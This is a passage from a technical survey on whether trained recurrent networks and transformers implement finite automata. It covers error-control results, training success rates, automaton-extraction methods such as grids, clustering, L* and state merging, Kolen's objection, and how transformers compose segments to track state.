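Another theory starts from the structure of the task. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, studied networks that combine a fixed number of group elements, a task that includes parity. They proved that a certain kind of two-layer network, starting from vanishingly small weights, learns the task one Fourier component at a time. Such a network needs a width exponential in the sequence length to learn the task perfectly. They also constructed a recurrent network that combines the elements one by one, but did not prove that training finds it. Neither theory proves that gradient descent on the actual weights of a recurrent network leads to a finite machine.

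### Whether small differences grow

Van Rossem and Saxe's extraction merges vectors that are close but not necessarily equal. If later steps enlarge the difference between them, the extracted automaton will eventually stop matching the network. This evidently didn't happen with their ReLU network at the lengths they tested, but some architectures can't correct such differences.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove this for networks whose step is affine in the state, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The class includes Mamba and DeltaNet. Take a string that returns every machine state to itself, such as 11 for parity. Its combined effect on a network state $h$ has the form $Ah + b$. If the network returns its "even" vector $c_0$ and its "odd" vector $c_1$ to themselves, subtracting the two equations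 gives

$$A(c_0 - c_1) = c_0 - c_1.$$

So an error along the line between the two states stays unchanged, and imperfect weights add new errors to it. A nonlinear network can instead pull vectors near $c_0$ towards $c_0$ and those near $c_1$ towards $c_1$. The result also covers networks with redundant states, provided that the average vectors for different machine states are distinct and the string leaves each average unchanged.

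Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences up to length 60 and tested them up to length 1,000. The best $\tanh$ networks stayed above 90% accuracy at length 1,000 on parity, counting modulo 6 and rearranging three objects. Most affine models failed earlier on the two harder tasks, typically when the spread of vectors within a class had grown about as large as the distance between classes. Several affine models reached length 1,000 on parity, but Chung and colleagues consider parity a weak test because an error can change sign with every 1 without growing large enough to change the answer. These results limit how widely the merging account applies, since van Rossem and Saxe assume a network flexible enough to behave like any smooth map.

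### How often training succeeds

A network often fits short strings without learning a finite machine, even when its architecture allows one. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), 19 LSTM runs on a set of fifteen tasks fitted the training lengths. Of these, 12 also worked on longer inputs, all on tasks that a finite automaton can solve. None of the 19 transformer runs that fitted the training lengths worked on longer inputs.

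*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes such failures to short training sequences, which expose the model to only some of the states that it later reaches. Starting training sequences from a wider range of states fixed the problem for sequences of about 32,000 items after 100 training steps. This fits the merging account, because once a network has become a finite machine, long strings lead only to states that short strings have already reached.

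Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found related evidence without extracting automata. When they trained recurrent networks on modular addition, training on examples of one length improved performance at other lengths. Transformers shared little between lengths, and training them on several lengths sometimes made them worse. Models that shared more between lengths tended to perform better on longer sequences.

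However, reusing the same step doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize to longer problems. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that apply one block repeatedly. The training problems had 2 to 10 swaps of five objects. A small model solved 90.6% of problems with 11 to 19 swaps, but only 4.6% of those with 20 to 40. A larger model solved 35.1% of the problems with 20 to 40 swaps, and even the strongest models were near chance on 40 to 80.

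The training signal also affects whether a network learns an automaton's states. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained a GRU, a common gated recurrent network, to predict the hidden state of small automata, including parity, and it was fully accurate even on inputs four times the training length. Allchin then used reinforcement learning, where the network chose about half of the letters and received a reward only if the automaton ended in an accepting state. On parity, a weak learning algorithm did no better than random play even with five times the usual training, and a linear classifier could not read the parity state from the network. A stronger algorithm recovered the state only partially. In a wider test with sparse rewards, networks fell short of Allchin's threshold for state recovery on 86 of 103 automata whose letters all permute the states.

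*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) reports that training with a standard supervised objective gave well-separated hidden states on simple data sets but not on challenging real-world ones. The remedy was to supervise the hidden state at every position and to encourage small recurrent weights, so that each step of the network would be less likely to magnify differences between states.

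## Recovering an automaton from a trained recurrent network

A network that has become a finite machine during training has weights but no transition table. Automaton extraction means producing that table. The main methods for recurrent networks appeared between the early 1990s and 2024. They differ in how they decide which hidden vectors to merge and in what they produce. Some give a candidate state map, a rule that assigns vectors to machine states. Others give only a machine that agrees with the network on the strings tested. For an ordinary trained network, none of them proves the one-step equation.

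### A small extraction by hand

Parity is too easy to show the main difficulty, because its two states already have different outputs. A better example is the task of reporting whether the last two letters were both 1. A single neuron can do this with the rule

$$h' = \frac{h + 2u}{3},$$

where $u$ is the letter, $h$ starts at 0, and the output is "yes" when $h > 0.85$. Each step divides the influence of older letters by three. These are the states after all strings of up to three letters.

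| Strings | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| empty, 0, 00, 000 | 0 | no |
| 100 | 0.074 | no |
| 10, 010 | 0.222 | no |
| 110 | 0.296 | no |
| 1, 01, 001 | 0.667 | no |
| 101 | 0.741 | no |
| 11, 011 | 0.889 | yes |
| 111 | 0.963 | yes |

Longer strings keep producing new values. Repeated 1s bring the state closer to 1 without reaching it, so a machine with one state per vector would need infinitely many states.

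Suppose we start with two cells, one for each output. A 0 always leads to the "no" cell, and a 1 leads from the "yes" cell back to itself. But a 1 can lead from the "no" cell to either cell. It takes 0.222 to 0.741, which is a "no" state, and 0.667 to 0.889, which is a "yes" state. These two cells therefore don't form a deterministic automaton.

We can repair this by splitting the "no" cell according to where an input of 1 leads. After that input, the next state exceeds 0.85 exactly when $h$ exceeds 0.55, so we split the cell at $h = 0.55$.

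| Cell | Next on 0 | Next on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| low: $h \le 0.55$ | low | middle |
| middle: $0.55 < h \le 0.85$ | low | high |
| high: $h > 0.85$ | low | high |

Every entry now holds for all $h$ from 0 to 1, which can be checked at the ends of each cell. The cells touch, so the map isn't continuous on the whole interval. But a network that starts at 0 only reaches states in the bands $[0,\frac13]$, $[\frac23,\frac79]$ and $[\frac89,1]$, and the map is a homomorphism on those bands. The extraction ended in a proof because the inequalities cover infinitely many states, including all those missing from the sample. Such inequalities are much harder to find for a network with hundreds of neurons, so extraction methods rely on sampled vectors instead.

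In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici describe CrySSMEx, an algorithm that automates this kind of splitting. It starts with one cell, splits cells whose outputs or next cells are ambiguous, merges cells that seem equivalent, and stops when every observed transition has a single destination. They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The first split gave five states, one for each class of predicted word. In that machine, the word "that" could lead to a state predicting either a singular or a plural verb, because the state before it didn't record whether the noun was singular or plural. The next round gave seven states. The finished machine is deterministic only on the data, and transitions that never occur there stay undefined.

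### Dividing the space into a grid

*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes a four-step procedure that sets the partition first and keeps it fixed.

1. Divide each neuron's range into $q$ equal intervals. With $N$ neurons, this gives $q^N$ cells.
2. Begin at the network's initial vector, whose cell is the machine's start state. Feed in each letter and note the cell of the resulting vector.
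3. If that cell is new, make it a machine state, and let the first vector to arrive stand for the whole cell from then on. If the cell is already a state, just record the transition.
4. When every state has a transition for every letter, minimise the machine.

The search usually reaches far fewer than $q^N$ cells. But step 3 tests each transition at only one vector, so it can't detect ambiguous transitions. The neuron from the hand example illustrates this problem.

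| Intervals | States found | After minimising | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | answers "no" to every string |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | wrongly answers "yes" to 1101 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | correct |

With four intervals, the top cell contains both 0.889, a "yes" state that the network reaches on 11, and 0.765, a "no" state that it reaches on 1101. The extraction reaches 0.889 first and uses it to represent both. The resulting machine agrees with the network on every string of up to three letters and has as many states as the correct machine.

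Omlin and Giles knew that the extracted automaton depends on $q$, so they increased $q$ from 2 and kept the first automaton that classified the whole training set correctly. In all their experiments, this was also the smallest such automaton. They tested the method on a random ten-state automaton, training 25 networks with eight state neurons on each of five training sets. These are the average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

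| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

The extracted automaton was often much better at the task than the network it came from. This is useful for learning the language, but it is a reason for caution when using the automaton to understand the network, because the two can't have the same behaviour if the network makes over 200 times as many errors.

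The errors occur because hidden vectors drift away from their proper regions on long strings. Networks of this type can avoid this drift. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles chose the weights by hand so that each neuron stays close to 0 or 1 at any string length. They built a random 100-state automaton into a network with 101 state neurons, and once the weights were strong enough, it made no errors on 1,000 strings of length 1,000.

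Grids don't scale to larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) tried two intervals per dimension in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, and even for their smallest networks the grid had $2^{50}$ cells. After 1,000 seconds the search was still incomplete, though it had often found over 60,000 states, and the partial automata could process almost no strings of length 1,000. Their accuracy on the strings they could process was often above 99%. But with so many cells, nearly every vector may have had its own, in which case the automaton was little more than a record of the network's runs.

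A grid does give a candidate state map, since every vector in a visited cell belongs to a machine state.

### Clustering the vectors

Clustering sets the cells according to where the vectors lie. A common method, $k$-means, searches for $k$ centres that minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. Each cluster becomes a machine state, and assigning any new vector to the cluster with the nearest centre gives a candidate state map.

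The $k$-means criterion uses only distance. In the hand example, the eight states are 0, 2, 6, 8, 18, 20, 24 and 26 in units of 1/27. With $k=3$, the correct grouping {0, 2, 6, 8}, {18, 20}, {24, 26} has a total squared distance of 44 in these units. The mirror image {0, 2}, {6, 8}, {18, 20, 24, 26} has the same total, but it merges "yes" and "no" states. No other grouping has a smaller total, so the criterion does not favor the correct grouping over its mirror image.

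Weiss and colleagues tried up to 100 clusters on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses. The best automata almost recognised parentheses nested up to three deep, but they also accepted some unbalanced strings. On a network trained to recognise email addresses, clustering produced an automaton that rejected everything.

### Learning by queries

Query learning can recover an automaton without looking at the network's hidden vectors. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query returns the correct output for one string. An equivalence query checks a proposed automaton and returns a string on which the automaton is wrong, if there is one.

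L* keeps a table whose rows are strings and whose columns are continuations. In the hand example, the table starts with one column, the empty continuation. The empty string, 0 and 1 all give "no", so L* proposes a one-state machine that always answers "no". The string 11 is a counterexample, so L* adds its last letter, 1, as a new column.

| String | Output now | Output after one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
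| empty | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes |
| 11 | yes | yes |

Each distinct row is a state. To find the transitions, L* appends a letter to each string and looks for the matching row. The strings 0, 10 and 110 match the first row, and 111 matches the third. The resulting three-state machine is correct. The rows correspond to the Myhill–Nerode classes, as far as the columns can separate them.

Answering a membership query only requires running the trained network. Equivalence queries are harder, because Bollig's undecidability theorem shows that no procedure can answer them for every recurrent network with ReLU neurons and exact rational arithmetic.

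Weiss and colleagues therefore compare L*'s automaton with a second automaton, which they build from a partition of the hidden vectors. The partition starts with one cell. A search follows the same strings through both automata and the network, looking for two kinds of conflict:

- The network and L*'s automaton give different outputs. The string is then a counterexample.
- One cell corresponds to two different states of L*'s automaton. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some continuation separates those two states. The search then runs the network on that continuation after each of the strings that led to the cell. If L*'s automaton is wrong on any of the results, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the cell contains vectors with different futures, and a classifier splits it in two.

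In the hand example, the strings 10 and 1 both lead to the "no" cell, and one more 1 separates them, which justifies the split at 0.55. (In practice the first split is more aggressive and cuts along about ten dimensions at once, because a very coarse partition can make the search accept a tiny, wrong automaton.)

Every counterexample found this way is a string that the network and L*'s automaton classify differently, so every state of L*'s automaton reflects a difference in the network's own behaviour. However, a search that ends without a conflict doesn't prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent, because the partition and L*'s automaton could both be wrong in the same way.

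The method worked well on small tasks. It recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for networks trained on each of the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over two letters. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random regular languages and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases the extraction finished and produced an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on. In one case it returned an incorrect two-state automaton.

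L* alone produces an automaton but doesn't map the network's state vectors to the automaton's states, because it uses only the network's outputs. The partition maps each vector to a cell, and when the partition's automaton agrees with L*'s, each cell corresponds to a state of L*'s automaton. If time runs out before the two agree, Weiss and colleagues return L*'s automaton because it is usually more accurate, but it may not correspond to the partition at all.

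### Mistakes in networks with perfect scores

The counterexamples were useful in themselves because they exposed errors in the network. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses until it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. They then used extraction and found within seconds that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

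No small automaton seemed to fit this network. After 178 seconds, L* produced a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training set was close to random. When a network hasn't learned its language properly, the search typically finds a few mistakes, builds a large automaton and then runs out of time. Weiss and colleagues found such cases "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores.

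A network trained on balanced parentheses correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings. After each counterexample, the automaton built by L* handled one more level of nesting, up to depth eight. The search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When random sampling replaced the partition in the search for counterexamples, the extracted automaton reached depth two for one network and depth three for another.

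Random sampling offers a simple statistical guarantee. Weiss (2021), in *Formal Abstractions of Neural Sequence Models*, describes a version by Mayr and Yovine that uses random sampling for equivalence queries. An automaton that disagrees with the network on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings passes $m$ independent tests with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. For one fixed automaton, 2,996 tests without a disagreement therefore rule out a disagreement rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this guarantee applies only to the distribution the test strings were drawn from. Random strings over the 38 characters of the email task almost never look like an email address, so a network could pass the test and still be wrong on many of the strings that matter.

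### Merging states in a prefix tree

The method in Merrill and Tsilivis's *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* samples a set of strings and builds a tree with one state for each prefix, labelled with the network's output there. It then merges two states if they have the same label and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, meaning that their cosine similarity is above $1-\kappa$ for some small $\kappa$. Finally, it minimises the resulting automaton.

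The justification assumes that the network is saturated, meaning that each $\tanh$ neuron is close to 1 or −1, so the hidden vectors are close to the corners of a cube. Two different corners in $d$ dimensions differ in at least one sign, so their cosine similarity is at most $1 - 2/d$. With 100 neurons, any $\kappa$ below 0.02 separates exact corners, but $\kappa$ must be smaller for vectors that are only near the corners.

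The method recovered faithful automata for all seven Tomita languages. It doesn't require equivalence queries or choosing the number of states in advance. Without saturation, the angle between states may not show which ones to merge. In the hand example, all the neuron's nonzero states point in the same direction. Because 0.222 and 0.667 also both give "no", the method would merge them, and reading a 1 from the merged state would again lead to two different states.

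In such a case the merged state keeps both transitions, which makes the machine nondeterministic. An equivalent deterministic automaton can always replace it, but the new states are sets of the old ones, so one hidden vector may belong to several of them. The mergers therefore supply a candidate state map on the sampled vectors only if they leave each state with one destination per letter. Otherwise they may yield only the final automaton, without such a map.

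### Making the network discrete

Another approach is to make the network's states discrete. Early versions did this during training. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) replaced each neuron's smooth output with a step function, and Das and Mozer trained a network together with a clustering procedure that pulled its noisy states back towards a finite set.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) discretize networks that have already been trained to choose actions in games and similar environments. For each network, they train an autoencoder, a second network that compresses a hidden vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1. They train another autoencoder for the network's observations, then insert both into the original network, so that it passes on only the information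 the codes preserve. If performance drops, they train the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities.

With a code of eight entries, the memory has at most $3^8 = 6{,}561$ values. The next code depends only on the current code and the code of the observation, so the map from the network's state to its code is a homomorphism by construction. The observation autoencoder supplies an input encoding, which these tasks need because a screen image is not a letter of an alphabet. These results hold for the altered network, and they describe the original only as far as the two behave alike.

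Koul and colleagues then run the altered network, record the transitions that occur and minimise the resulting table. For a network that played the Atari game Pong perfectly, three memory states and ten observations were enough. In some other games the machines showed that the network made no meaningful use of its memory, and in others that it made no meaningful use of its observations. Koul and colleagues had to train a continuous network first because they couldn't train networks with discrete memory to play Atari games well from scratch.

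### From states to programs

A transition table with thousands of rows is hard to read, even when a short formula generates them all. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) therefore turn the network into a Python program in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, for example by changing the coordinates of the hidden space and rounding weights that are close to integers. Next, it looks for a way to represent the clusters of hidden vectors as points on an integer lattice or as a set of bits.

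Suppose the hidden states are one-dimensional, with values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so the states are $1.5k + 0.2$ for $k = 1, 2, 4, 5$. The map from the state to $k$ is a candidate state map. Unlike a list of clusters, it extends to values that never occurred, such as $k=3$. The last stage is to search for the shortest formula that gives the next $k$ from the current $k$ and the input.

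MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including running parity. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing code from examples, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, so MIPS's failures came from extracting the program, not from training the network.

Some extractions failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. Others failed because the network stored information in continuous quantities, as it did when tracking which number had appeared most often. The number of states a task needs doesn't fully explain which tasks failed. For example, MIPS failed to extract a program for checking whether the number of letters so far is even, which needs only two states, as parity does.

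MIPS extracted a program that adds two binary numbers by the schoolbook method of carrying a digit. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds numbers of any length correctly. Extending the proof from the program to the network would also require showing that the map from hidden vectors to bits satisfies the one-step equation.

### When the states decode only in groups

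Michalenko and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from a known minimal automaton. Their classifiers read its state from the hidden vector more accurately after they merged some states into a "superstate". To choose the mergers, they tried every pair of states, kept the merger that raised the classifier's accuracy most, and repeated. The first few mergers were consistent across networks with different numbers of hidden units.

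They scored the result in two ways. Decoding accuracy is how often the classifier gives the right superstate. Transitional accuracy is how often the equation

$$\alpha\big(f(h')\big) = \alpha\big(\delta(f(h), a)\big)$$

holds, where $f$ is the classifier, the letter $a$ takes the network from $h$ to $h'$, and $\alpha$ sends each automaton state to its superstate. This is a weaker version of the one-step equation. It starts from the full state that the classifier reads, but it checks only the superstate one step later. The two scores can come apart, and Michalenko and colleagues point out that a map can have high decoding accuracy even if it doesn't preserve transitions. Both scores would also be perfect if all the states formed one superstate, so they mean something only alongside the number of mergers.

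A superstate resembles the "no" cell before the split. In the hand example, merging "low" with "middle" would make classification easier, but reading a 1 from the merged state could then lead to two different states. Because the automaton was already minimal, a map onto superstates can't be an output-preserving homomorphism. It gives only partial information about which automaton state the network is in.

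Some of the mergers make sense. In one six-state automaton, two states each tracked a run of the digits 4 to 6, at different points in the string, and the network's vectors for the two overlapped. This suggests that the network represented what the two states share more clearly than how they differ.

### Languages that need more than finite memory

No finite automaton recognises balanced parentheses of every depth, so an extraction from a network that had learned them could never finish. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict languages that no finite automaton can recognise. If an extracted automaton keeps growing, the network may have learned such a language, or it may have learned its target language badly.

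By 2021, researchers had developed extraction methods for other kinds of machine. Weiss surveys several that produce weighted automata and two that produce context-free grammars. Weighted automata attach numbers to transitions, so they suit networks that output probabilities. Context-free grammars can describe nesting of any depth. More recently, van Rossem and Saxe used extraction to study training.

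### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in 1994 that extracted machines can be illusions. Part of the argument rests on the chaotic networks described earlier. Kolen also argued, more generally, that how an observer divides the state space can determine what kind of machine the observer finds.

Kolen's example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "l" if the dot is in the left half and "r" if it is in the right half. If the wheel makes a twelfth of a turn between looks, the record repeats six r's and six l's. Other speeds give runs of other lengths, but the two runs are always nearly equal. All such patterns together form a context-free language, which no finite automaton recognises. If the observer divides the circle into thirds instead, the same wheels produce patterns with three nearly equal runs, and these form a context-sensitive language,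 a more complex type. Kolen concluded that it is the researcher's bias that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton.

The example is weaker than it looks, because these languages combine the records of wheels with many different speeds. A single wheel that makes a twelfth of a turn at each step is a cycle of twelve states under either division, and only the labels on the states differ. But the record of a wheel that moves by an irrational fraction of a turn never settles into a repeating pattern, so no finite-state machine can produce it, although one can match any finite stretch of it.

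The best reply to Kolen starts from his own definition, which treats two states as the same when they are behaviourally equivalent. Once the letters and outputs are fixed, this equivalence determines the minimal machine, so the observer has no further choice. Blair and Pollack's splitting procedure, CrySSMEx and the refinement by Weiss and colleagues all use future behaviour to correct the partition, while L* on its own uses no partition. Chaos is also less of a problem for networks that tolerate noise, because by Casey's theorem such a network has a separate closed region for each machine state.

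Building discrete states into training is another possible reply, but it didn't satisfy Kolen. If a network's neurons are step functions, its states "cluster" only as a digital circuit's states do, and algorithms such as Angluin's already learn regular languages without a network. He did accept extraction as engineering. Someone who trains a network only to obtain a finite machine can discard the network afterwards, so it doesn't matter whether the machine describes the network.

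Two parts of the objection still hold. First, the observer chooses which inputs and outputs to count, so the quarter-turn network from earlier is a parity machine under one choice and a counter modulo 4 under another. Second, it is very hard to tell from observations alone whether a system is deterministic with many states or nondeterministic with few. This problem arises whenever someone finds an ambiguous transition in a large network, because another split might resolve it or might only reveal another ambiguity.

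## Transformers, which have no single running state

A recurrent network computes its next state vector from its current one and the next letter, and the definition of a homomorphism depends on this. Transformers have no such state vector.

In a causal transformer, the kind behind most language models, each layer computes its vector at a given position from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. Information therefore moves rightwards along the string and up through the layers, but never back down. No later position uses the top-layer vector at position 8, so that vector affects only the output at position 8. Even if a classifier can easily decode "odd" from it, the network can't use it to compute the state at position 9.

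Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a transformer updating a state letter by letter must compute each new state at least one layer above the state it depends on. The network therefore runs out of layers after a fixed number of letters.

### Where a map could live

One option is to keep the top-layer vector and ask less of it. Write $F(w)$ for the top-layer vector at the last position after the string $w$. A state map $\psi$ can then satisfy

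$$\psi(F(w)) = \delta(q_0, w) \quad \text{for every string } w,$$

where $q_0$ is the start state. This looks like the equation for recurrent networks, but it is much harder to prove. For the $\tanh$ parity neuron, it was enough to check one step on two bands of states, and induction did the rest. Here $F(w\sigma)$ is not a function of $F(w)$ and $\sigma$, so there is no single step to check.

A second option is the cache, the numbers a language model stores at each layer for use at later positions. The cache and the next letter determine the next cache, so it is a state in the strict sense. But it grows with every letter, and in exact arithmetic one can usually recover the whole string from it. This makes homomorphisms too easy to find. For any automaton, the map that recovers the string from the cache and runs the automaton on it satisfies the one-step equation, whatever the transformer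 has learned. Only the output condition then tests the transformer, and it requires the transformer to answer correctly on every string.

A transformer can also keep its state in text. When it writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought), its words become input, which carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. If it writes "odd, odd, even, odd" while working through 1011, the last written word is a compact running state.

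A vector inside the network can represent a segment of the string instead of a state. The map then sends the vector to an element of the transition monoid, the function from states to states that the segment induces.

### Composing segments

For parity on the string 1011, for example, the letter 1 induces the swap $S$ and the letter 0 induces the identity $I$. In the first layer, each position composes its function with that of the position before it. In the second layer, each position composes its result with the result from two positions back. Positions with nothing that far back keep their current function.

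| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Function of the letter | $S$ | $I$ | $S$ | $S$ |
| After layer 1 | $S$ | $S$ | $S$ | $I$ |
| After layer 2 | $S$ | $S$ | $I$ | $S$ |
| Applied to "even" | odd | odd | even | odd |

The last row matches the states that the parity machine visits, but the computation took two rounds instead of four. Composition is associative, so the network can combine letters 3 and 4 before it has processed letters 1 and 2. The state after letter 2 hasn't been computed at that point, so the network needs a function that gives the ending state for each of the two possibilities.

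After layer $l$, each position has combined the last $2^l$ letters. Seven layers are therefore enough for 100 letters, and thirty are enough for more than a billion. Marchetti and colleagues constructed multilayer networks that combine adjacent pairs in this way for any finite group.

The one-step equation has a matching version here. If a layer combines segment vectors $a$ and $b$ into $g(a,b)$, then $\psi(g(a,b))$ must be the function $\psi(a)$ followed by $\psi(b)$. Each layer has its own weights, so one has to check this condition for each layer. Even if every layer satisfies it, the guarantee covers only inputs of up to $2^L$ letters for a network with $L$ layers.

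### Shortcuts to automata

This way of analysing transformers goes back to Liu and colleagues in 2022. They define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length $T$, whose depth grows more slowly than $T$ and whose outputs give the right state after every letter. They also want the width to grow at most polynomially, because a wide enough network could memorise the answer to every string.

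Their first theorem is that every semiautomaton has a shortcut whose depth is proportional to $\log T$. The shortcut composes transition functions in pairs. A vector can store each function by listing where it sends each state, so the vector's length only needs to grow in proportion to the number of states.

For soluble machines, which decompose into flip-flops and counters, a second theorem gives a depth that doesn't depend on $T$. One layer can handle a flip-flop by attending to the most recent letter that set or reset it, and another can handle a counter by adding up letters at every position in parallel. For the remaining machines, such as one that tracks arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, constant depth and polynomial width are not enough unless $\mathsf{TC}^0 = \mathsf{NC}^1$. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives examples of code in which predicting the next token requires solving a problem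 of this kind.

Some machines allow even shallower solutions. Suppose a walker moves left or right along a corridor of $n$ squares and stays put if a wall blocks its move. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to track its position for any $n$. The construction finds the last time the walker was at a wall, since earlier moves no longer matter. In a trained network, they found attention heads that picked out the times when the walker was at a wall.

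Transformers with 1 to 16 layers were trained on 19 semiautomata, using strings of length 100. For every finite machine, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same length, though training was unstable and many runs did worse.

The solutions were brittle, however. A parity network that counts the 1s must also learn which counts are odd, and it can only learn this for counts that occur in training. If each letter is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a string of length 100 almost always has between 35 and 65 1s. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell even at the same length, with errors at counts that were rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Varying the position numbers during training helped but didn't solve the problem, while an LSTM had perfect accuracy on all these tests.

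The count can serve as the state for parity, because mapping each whole number to "even" or "odd" is a homomorphism from an unbounded counter onto the parity machine. The trained transformer had learned this map for a limited range of counts and had no rule for counts outside that range.

### How language models track permutations

Correct answers alone are not enough to tell whether a trained transformer composes segments. To find out, Li, Guo and Andreas (*(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, 2025) trained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects. The models had to give the current arrangement after each permutation. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model.

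They first worked out what results different algorithms would produce on two tests. The first is probing, which uses a linear classifier to predict the current arrangement from the vectors at each layer. If the model works step by step, the classifier succeeds at one more position with each layer, whereas if the model composes segments, the number of such positions doubles with each layer. After five layers, the classifier would succeed at about 5 out of 100 positions in the first case and about 32 in the second.

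The second test is prefix patching. The researchers change the first permutation in a sequence, run the model on the altered sequence, and then restore the original activations at one layer for a prefix of the sequence. If the model composes segments, information about the first permutation moves right faster at deeper layers, so the restored prefix must grow exponentially with depth to bring back the original answer.

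Both tests gave the exponential pattern, and neither gave evidence of a step-by-step or a constant-depth algorithm. But one group of models seemed to compose whole permutations, while the other first computed the parity of the current arrangement and then composed segments to find the rest. Li and colleagues call these the associative algorithm and the parity-associative algorithm.

An arrangement's parity is whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. Mapping each arrangement to its parity is a homomorphism onto the parity machine, so models with the parity-associative algorithm first compute a two-state quotient of the full machine. A classifier could read parity from their early layers, and some of their early attention heads attended mainly to odd permutations, as a counting method would require. With three objects, the vectors for the six arrangements formed a triangular prism,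 with parity along one axis and three clusters around it. In models with the associative algorithm, a classifier could read parity only at the last layer or not at all.

Which of the two algorithms a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change the result. The initial training task could also steer the result. Models first trained to predict parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, while models first trained on next-token prediction, using artificial documents written in permutation symbols, always learned the associative one.

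Models of both types were nearly perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed correct at longer lengths than the full arrangement did. The associative models were generally more accurate on longer sequences.

Li and colleagues note that these patterns are necessary for the algorithms but not sufficient. The probes look for the current arrangement and its parity, but the associative algorithm also predicts that vectors at later positions encode the product of only the most recent permutations. Reading out those products and checking that each layer composes them correctly would test the segment version of the one-step equation more directly.

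### Extracting automata from the final vectors

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead looked for states in the top-layer vectors. A Moore machine is an automaton with an output label on each state. They adapted the method by Weiss and colleagues, which combines the L* algorithm with a partition of the network's vectors. They note that the transformer's whole computation, from string to top-layer vector, corresponds to $\delta(q_0, w)$, and that no part of the network corresponds to a single transition.

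They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings of length 32 and tested them on strings of length 100, with three runs per language. These results cover three of the tasks and give accuracy over the last ten positions.

| Task | Transformer's accuracy | Extracted machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that gave the correct machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are all letters 1? | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
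| Position in a three-square corridor | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

On parity, the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 letters on average, and near the end of long strings they did no better than guessing. Yet two of the three extractions returned the exact two-state parity machine, each in under a quarter of a second. The search for counterexamples begins with short strings, which the network gets right, and it stopped before reaching any that the network gets wrong. The extracted machine is therefore correct for the task but doesn't describe the network beyond short strings.

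In another experiment, extraction correctly revealed why a transformer failed. Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings in the language. For the language of strings with no 0s, this meant the training data had no examples of what should happen after a 0. The transformer scored 0% at the end of the test strings, but the extracted machine predicted its answers perfectly. That machine was the correct one without its dead state, from which no continuation can lead to acceptance.

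They also show that a common scoring method can hide this kind of error. Some studies ask the network which letters may come next and reject a string at the first letter the network ruled out. The network's behavior after that letter doesn't affect the score, so a network can get a perfect score without having learned the dead state.

### Automata in written reasoning

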